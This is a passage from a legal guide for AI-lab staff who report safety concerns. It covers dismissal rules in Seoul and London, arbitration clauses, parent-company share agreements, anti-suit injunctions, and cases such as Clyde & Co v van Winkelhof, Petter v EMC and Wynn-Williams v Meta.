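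A lab might employ three researchers through a Korean subsidiary and four sales staff through another group company's Seoul branch. If the same managers run both teams as one operation, a researcher has a good argument that the office has seven employees. Her colleagues in San Francisco do not count, however closely she works with them. The number is normally averaged over the month before the dismissal, so she should keep the Seoul staff list and organisation chart for that month.

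If the Seoul office has fewer than five employees, the lab can usually end a permanent contract with notice and without giving a reason. An employee's contract may still protect her if it says the lab will dismiss her only for cause, because Korean courts can enforce such a promise in a small workplace. The whistleblower Act has no five-person threshold, so reporting a breach of a law it lists could save her job where the Labour Standards Act cannot.

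### When the contract chooses American law or courts

Under Article 48 of the Private International Law Act, a clause choosing Californian law cannot take away the mandatory protections of the country where the employee habitually works, which for staff in Seoul is Korea. If she has no single habitual place of work, the protections are those of the country where the office that hired her is located. A researcher in Seoul, unlike one in Tokyo, does not have to notify the lab of the particular rules she wants applied, but she should still set them out in her claim.

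Article 43 lets an employee sue her employer in Korea if she habitually works there or if Korea is where she last habitually worked. A clause in the original contract that allows only Californian courts does not remove this right. The parties can agree to a foreign court after the dispute arises, or at any time if the agreement only gives the employee an additional place to sue. An employer generally has to sue her where she lives or habitually works.

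These rules cover only the employer. To sue a parent company that did not sign her employment contract, she can make much the same arguments as in Tokyo. She can argue that the parent committed a civil wrong with foreseeable effects in Korea, or that her claim against it is closely connected with her claim against the subsidiary. A Korean court can also decline a case in exceptional circumstances, as a Japanese court can.

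### The example researcher in Seoul

The researcher works in Seoul for a Korean subsidiary, so Korean law governs her basic protection and she can bring her claim in Korea. As in Tokyo, her report probably falls outside the whistleblower Act unless the missing test also broke a law listed in the Act's annex. If the lab offers the model in Korea, she should first check whether the annex lists the AI Basic Act.

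If the Seoul office has at least five employees, her best claim is for unfair dismissal at the Labour Relations Commission. If it has three, she may have little more than a claim for notice pay unless she can fit her report within the whistleblower Act. For her dismissal on 7 December 2026 and her removal from the project on 16 November, these are the dates to work to:

| Step | Safest last day |
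|---|---|
| Ask the Labour Relations Commission to review the removal, if it counts as a transfer or punishment | 16 February 2027 |
| Ask the Labour Relations Commission to review the dismissal | 5 March 2027 |
| Ask the Anti-Corruption Commission for protection over the removal | 16 November 2027 |
| Ask the Anti-Corruption Commission for protection over the dismissal | 7 December 2027 |
| Sue for damages over the dismissal | 7 December 2029 |

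The three-month limit for challenging the dismissal at the Labour Relations Commission ends on Sunday 7 March, so she should file by Friday 5 March. She can't count on the longer deadline at the Anti-Corruption Commission, which may reject an application from someone who has already sought relief under another law. She should decide with a lawyer which body to use while both are still open to her. If her office has five or more employees and no listed law was clearly broken, the Labour Relations Commission is the better choice.

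## Arbitration clauses, foreign courts and competing lawsuits

Japanese, South Korean and British law let a local employee sue her employer at home even if her contract names an American court. But the company can still use its contracts to bring claims against her. A researcher who wins her dismissal case in London may still have to defend herself in San Francisco against claims over her shares or what she disclosed.

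### Which contract the dispute is about

The parent company grants shares to the London subsidiary's staff under its own contract, and may want a separate confidentiality agreement with them because it owns the models and trade secrets. Both agreements may specify Californian or Delaware law and require disputes to go to an American court or arbitrator.

These agreements can matter more to a whistleblower than her salary does. If she breaks a confidentiality promise, a share agreement may let the parent company cancel shares she has not yet fully earned or reclaim money from shares she has sold. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees in its exit documents with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

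She should check who signed each agreement, which law it chooses, and whether it names a court or an arbitrator. She should also check whether any arbitration clause covers disputes with the parent "and its affiliates", because that wording may be meant to cover her dismissal by the subsidiary too.

### Why a lab cannot force a dismissal claim into arbitration

Section 203 of the ERA voids a provision that purports to exclude or limit the Act, or to stop someone from bringing a claim under it in an employment tribunal. The section applies to any agreement, "whether a contract of employment or not", so it also covers a clause in a share plan.

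The High Court applied this section to a whistleblower in 2011. Krista Bates van Winkelhof, the solicitor who had reported alleged bribery in Tanzania, had accepted the three-stage dispute procedure of her firm, Clyde & Co. The management board had 28 days to resolve the matter. If it failed, the two sides had to try to settle with outside help, and after 30 days either could insist on a final decision by an arbitrator. When she took her whistleblowing and discrimination claims to a tribunal, the firm asked the High Court to make her pause them.

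Employment Cases Update's *Clyde & Anor v van Winkelhof* (2011) records that the firm's barrister changed his position during the hearing, conceding that a pause for final arbitration would breach the statutes. He asked instead for a pause so that van Winkelhof could comply with the procedure as a whole, arguing that this would only delay her claims. Mrs Justice Slade refused because either side could trigger an arbitration that would permanently settle the dispute. The clause would therefore prevent the tribunal claims from continuing, and section 203 made it void. Slade thought that even a pause for the first two stages would be unenforceable, because a private agreement would be delaying the claim.

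Her view of the first two stages is less secure. In *Clyde & Co Llp & Anor v Winkelhof*, Aikens (2011) gave the firm permission to appeal because its argument about those stages had a reasonable prospect of success. The firm accepted that it could not use the arbitration stage. The Lawyer's *Clydes settles whistleblowing claim with former partner Bates van Winkelhof* reports that the two sides later settled confidentially out of court. A lab might therefore be able to insist on a short attempt at mediation, but not on final arbitration of a whistleblowing claim under the ERA.

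That case concerned arbitration in London, but section 203 makes no exception for arbitration abroad. The clause would not bind a tribunal hearing the example researcher's claim, even if it expressly covered her dismissal.

Section 203 still allows an employee to settle, either through Acas or by a written agreement about the particular claim. Before she signs a written agreement, an independent, insured adviser must explain its effect on her right to go to a tribunal. The agreement must also name the adviser and state that it meets the legal conditions. A severance agreement that she signs without advice does not end her claim under the ERA.

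### Whether section 43J covers an agreement with the parent

Section 43J of the ERA (*Part IVA Protected disclosures*, 2024), which bans clauses that prevent protected disclosures, also applies to settlements. A researcher can accept money to drop her claim, but the subsidiary can't enforce her promise never to make a protected disclosure.

Unlike section 203, section 43J covers only an agreement "between a worker and his employer". On its ordinary meaning, it therefore leaves out a confidentiality agreement that the researcher made only with the American parent.

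Her best argument that section 43J covers the parent's agreement is the section's purpose. A narrow reading would let a group avoid the section by having a different company sign the confidentiality agreement. The argument is stronger if the subsidiary made her sign the parent's agreement as a condition of the job, or if the agreement also protects the subsidiary's information. Someone hired through an employer of record can also point to the wider definition of "employer" in section 43K.

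She could also rely on section 203, since a clause that cancels her shares because of a protected disclosure arguably limits the operation of the Act. But Parliament would have had little need for section 43J if section 203 already made every such clause void. The lab can also point out that Parliament chose the word "employer" and could have added "or an associated company".

None of the cases discussed here settles the question. The argument from purpose is reasonable, but an English judge could reject it. An arbitrator in San Francisco applying Californian law may not consider section 43J at all. A researcher bound by such an agreement should check what American law allows before she makes a report. A federal statute protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to an American government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected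 breach of law. That rule may cover a letter to California's Attorney General, but it does not cover one to a British MP. The ERA protects a letter to an MP more readily than one to the Attorney General, so writing to the MP is safer in a London tribunal but may be riskier in an American court.

A new British restriction on confidentiality agreements will not fill this gap. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the restriction will void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. It will therefore not cover disclosures about a missing safety test. It is due in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements.

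### When an English court will stop an American lawsuit

Section 15C of the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982 gives employees several places to sue but gives employers far less choice. Under subsection (3), an employer can sue an employee who is domiciled in the United Kingdom only in the part of the country where she is domiciled. Under subsection (6), an agreement can override these rules only if the two sides made it after the dispute arose, or if it gives the employee extra places to sue.

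A clause in her original share agreement that names a Californian court therefore does not take away this protection. A severance agreement she signs after the lab dismisses her might, so she should check whether it names a court as well as how much it pays.

An American judge does not have to follow section 15C, but an English court can enforce its protection with an anti-suit injunction, which orders the employer not to continue the American case. Foxton (2023), in *Robert Gagliardi v. Evolution Capital Management*, traces this use to *Samengo-Turner v Marsh & McLennan* (2007), the case about bonus agreements that British employees had signed for the benefit of an American group.

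Those agreements gave the New York courts exclusive power over disputes. The American companies sued there, and the New York court accepted the case because the clause was clear. Lord Justice Tuckey said that the Court of Appeal would normally have upheld the clause too, but the European rule then in force entitled the employees to be sued only in England. The New York court could not apply that rule, and the employees would have lost their right without an injunction, so the Court of Appeal granted one. The companies could still enforce the bonus agreements in England.

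*Petter v EMC* (2015) extended this to shares from a parent company. EMC, the Massachusetts parent, sued there over Petter's stock. As Osborne Clarke explains, he then sued in England and asked for an anti-suit injunction. The first judge refused and would have let both cases continue. The Court of Appeal treated EMC as an employer for this purpose, followed *Samengo-Turner*, and granted the injunction. Lord Justice Moore-Bick said courts should ordinarily grant one in such cases.

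Robert Gagliardi's case applied the same approach after Brexit. Gagliardi, an American citizen who had lived in London since 2012, took a job in 2021 with Evolution, an investment adviser based in Nevada. His contract placed the job in Nevada but let him work remotely from wherever he chose, and he worked in London for nearly a year. After the job ended, he sued in England for unpaid bonuses. Mediation failed on 9 November 2022. That evening Evolution sued him in New York, asking the court to declare that Evolution owed him nothing and to order him to repay earlier bonuses.

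Mr Justice Foxton required Gagliardi to show "a high degree of probability" that section 15C protected him. Evolution argued that he had planned to move to America, but its witnesses named several possible cities and gave no date. He rented a house in London, and his three children went to school there. Evolution also said he was too independent to be an employee. Foxton rejected this because Gagliardi reported to the company's founder, followed its rules and had not written his own contract.

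The judge found no strong reason to refuse an order stopping Evolution from continuing the New York case, even though the New York court had already decided it could hear the case. But he would not make Evolution withdraw it, because that would have been exceptional at such an early stage and Evolution wanted to challenge *Samengo-Turner* in a higher court. Instead, he required Evolution to join Gagliardi in asking the New York court to pause the case or give Gagliardi more time to respond.

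Gagliardi's arrangement resembles that of a researcher who is employed directly by a San Francisco lab and allowed to work from London. Such a researcher can use section 15C(3) without a British contract, but she must live in Britain and have a substantial connection with it. The law presumes that connection once she has lived there for three months, unless the employer proves otherwise.

### The objection that these orders interfere with foreign courts

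An anti-suit injunction makes it very difficult for a foreign court to hear a case that its own law allows. In these cases, the foreign courts were in a friendly country with a respected legal system. The usual answer to this concern is that the order is addressed to the company, not the court. Tuckey accepted this but acknowledged that not everyone would agree and that English courts should be cautious.

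Lord Justice Vos had a different concern in *Petter*. The employee had accepted valuable shares under an agreement that named the Massachusetts courts, yet EMC had to give up its contractual right to sue there or risk contempt of an English court. Vos followed *Samengo-Turner* but saw some merit in letting both cases proceed. The barrister Thomas Raphael and the legal scholar Adrian Briggs have also strongly criticised these decisions. Another argument, which nobody put to the court in *Petter*, is that the rule on where employers may sue serves the public interest and does not give an employee a private right that an injunction can protect.

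Lord Justice Sales defended the injunctions because employees usually have less bargaining power. An employee who wants the shares generally has to accept the parent's terms, so her signature is poor evidence that she freely agreed to be sued in Massachusetts. Tuckey added that a multinational must expect to follow the employment laws of the places where it employs people. These arguments are persuasive for someone whose job is in London but less so for someone who did the job in California and moved to London afterwards, although section 15C(3) refers only to where she is domiciled.

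English courts sometimes refuse to stop employees from suing abroad. In *Clyde & Co v Jalan* (2026), the firm sought an injunction to stop an employee in Dubai from suing there over his bonus, because one of his employment documents required arbitration in London. Mishcon de Reya's *When arbitration clauses unravel* (2026) reports that Mr Justice Michael Green refused because the documents conflicted and the firm had not shown that the arbitration agreement was still binding. He would have refused even if it had been, because Jalan was following the employment law of the place where he worked. That second reason was not necessary to the result, but it reflects the same concern for employees as *Petter*.

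Section 15C(3) also makes it easier for an employer to sue in England. Darren Perrin, a consultant with a home in Stockport, spent about 60 per cent of his working time in the Middle East, and almost all his clients were in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. His former employer sued him in London after 24 people left for a competitor. According to Solicitors Journal's *Roland Berger v Perrin*, the court refused to pause the case even though the dispute was centred on the Middle East. A researcher at an AI lab who moves to Tokyo but keeps a home in London might likewise have to defend a confidentiality claim in England.

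### Why arbitration is harder to stop

Samengo-Turner, Petter and Gagliardi all faced lawsuits in American courts, but the example researcher's share agreement requires arbitration. This weakens her position considerably, because Section 15C applies only to matters within the scope of the old European rules on jurisdiction, which excluded arbitration.

The Court of Appeal considered the parallel rule for consumers in *Soleymani v Nifty Gateway* (2022). Amir Soleymani, a British collector, had bid for a digital artwork on an American website whose terms required arbitration in New York. The court held that the consumer rule did not cover his challenge to the arbitration agreement, but it ordered a trial in England on whether British consumer law prevented the agreement from binding him.

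A researcher could make a similar argument from section 203 if the parent asked an arbitrator to decide her whistleblowing claim. She would find it much harder to stop an arbitration that was only about the terms of her shares. English courts can order someone not to pursue an arbitration abroad, but they rarely do.

### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), lives in London, but an American arbitrator's order restricts what she can say about the company. Facebook dismissed her in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement, promising not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and to arbitrate disputes.

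In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir about her time at Meta. According to her 2026 complaint, *Sarah Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta began an arbitration on 7 March and sent notice of the urgent hearing to an email address that no longer worked. She did not attend. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. On 12 March he ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging comments, whether or not she believed they were true. He had no power over her publishers, who had not signed the severance agreement, so the book came out.

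A process server delivered the order to her London home the next day. PPC Land reports that Meta is claiming $50,000 for each alleged breach of the severance agreement, plus other damages and some of the book's proceeds. In March 2026, Meta asked the main arbitrator to impose $1,500 for each breach of the order.

Sarah Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in San Francisco on 25 June 2026. She wants the court to stop the arbitration and set the order aside, according to her lawyers' statement, *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Selendy Gay, 2026). She argues that she signed the agreement under duress and that the order violates the American constitution's protection of free speech. Meta replied that she was using the legal process to sell books, and called her memoir "disparaging and riddled with false claims", according to Fortune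 (2026). At a hearing in August, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a payout of $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she was still under the order in early December.

Living in London has not given her an obvious defence under British law. Section 15C does not cover arbitration. Her severance agreement was with her employer, so the parent-company problem under section 43J does not arise, but that section protects only disclosures that qualify under the ERA. She worked for an American company, and British law would cover her job only if it had a strong enough connection with Britain. A published memoir would also have to meet the conditions for disclosures to outsiders, which exclude disclosures made for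 personal gain. A London researcher who reports a missing test to a regulator would have a much better case on both points.

Meta would have to ask an English court to enforce the order in Britain. The order refers to the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards. An English court could refuse if she had not received proper notice or if enforcement would violate public policy, and she could argue that a temporary order is not yet an enforceable award. But such an order may be effective even if the company never enforces it, because someone who expects a final award of millions of dollars against her has a strong reason to stay silent in the meantime, particularly if she earns money in America that the company could collect.

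Wynn-Williams also relies on a 2022 American statute that lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration, but this statute would not help a researcher whose only complaint is about safety. *Meta's Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil Rights Act 'Retaliation' Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a New York judge sent another former Meta employee's retaliation case to arbitration because it did not involve alleged sexual harassment.

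### Collecting a British award from an American parent

An unfair dismissal award is made against the subsidiary, and the researcher can collect it in Britain as if the County Court had ordered the payment. If the subsidiary has no money, she cannot collect the award from the parent company in San Francisco, because a parent does not owe its subsidiary's debts. She needs a separate award against the parent, for example for a detriment it imposed as the subsidiary's agent.

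If the parent has assets in Britain, including its shares in the subsidiary, she can try to enforce that award against them. Otherwise she has to go to an American court. She cannot use the New York Convention, because it covers arbitration awards and not the decisions of public tribunals. State law determines whether an American court will enforce a British judgment, and California has a statute on foreign money judgments. She would ask a Californian court to recognise the award, and if it did, she could collect the money as she would under a local judgment.

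The statute applies only to final money judgments, so it would not enforce an order to give her job back. It refers to judgments of a "court", and the parent might argue that an employment tribunal is not one. She could answer that a tribunal is a public body that decides legal claims, and that English law treats its awards like court orders.

A more serious objection is that the tribunal had no power over the parent. A Californian court judges this by its own standards, so winning the argument about section 15C in London may not be enough. The parent usually loses this objection if it defended the London claim on its merits, but keeps it if it ignored the claim or appeared only to dispute jurisdiction. In those cases, it can argue that the London office belongs to the subsidiary and that it has no office of its own in Britain.

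A Californian court may also refuse recognition if the British case broke an agreement to resolve the dispute elsewhere, or if the award conflicts with another final judgment. The parent could raise the first objection by citing its arbitration clause, even though section 203 makes that clause void in the London tribunal. The researcher should therefore base her claim against the parent on her treatment at work and keep it separate from any claim that the parent broke the share agreement.

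### The example researcher's two disputes

The London subsidiary dismissed the example researcher on 7 December 2026. Suppose that in January the parent starts an arbitration in San Francisco, seeking a ruling that she lost her unvested shares (those she had not yet fully earned) when her job ended, and that her report broke her promise of confidentiality.

| Dispute | Opponent | Likely forum | Main British protection |
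|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Subsidiary | Employment tribunal in London | Section 203 |
| Shares, under the arbitration clause | Parent | Arbitration in America | Little, unless the parent tries to arbitrate her ERA claim |
| Confidentiality, if the parent sues in a Californian court | Parent | England, if she obtains an injunction | Section 15C(3) |

She should bring her dismissal claim in London within the usual deadlines, because the arbitration does not pause them. If the subsidiary asks the tribunal to wait for the arbitrator, she can oppose the delay by citing section 203 and *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof*. The tribunal controls its own timetable and might still agree to a short pause, but the share agreement cannot require one.

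Her award against the subsidiary can include the value of the lost shares, which might be £300,000. Share plans often exclude compensation for shares lost through dismissal, but she can argue that section 203 makes such a term void so far as it limits an award under the ERA. She may therefore recover the shares' value without winning the arbitration. If the arbitrator later restores the same shares, she cannot keep both them and the £300,000.

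She should respond to the arbitration, because the arbitrator can decide without her and the parent could then ask an English court to enforce the award under the New York Convention. She should have an American lawyer object in writing at the start to any attempt to decide her ERA claim, and then defend the share dispute. The cost of arbitration alone may not defeat the clause, since a well-paid researcher can more easily afford it than the driver in *Uber v Heller* could.

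The reason for her dismissal could come up in both cases. If the arbitrator finds first that she lost her job for mishandling confidential information, the subsidiary will rely on that finding in London. She can reply that the subsidiary was not a party to the arbitration and that the arbitrator was not applying the ERA. To reduce the risk, she can ask the arbitrator to decide only what the share agreement requires, and ask the London tribunal for an early hearing.

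If the parent sues her in a Californian court instead, she should quickly ask an English lawyer about an anti-suit injunction. Her case would be close to Petter's. Delay would weaken her application, and so would defending the Californian case on its merits before objecting. Applying is expensive, and if she loses she may have to pay some of the parent's legal costs. If she wins and the parent continues the Californian case anyway, the English court can fine it for contempt and seize its assets in England.
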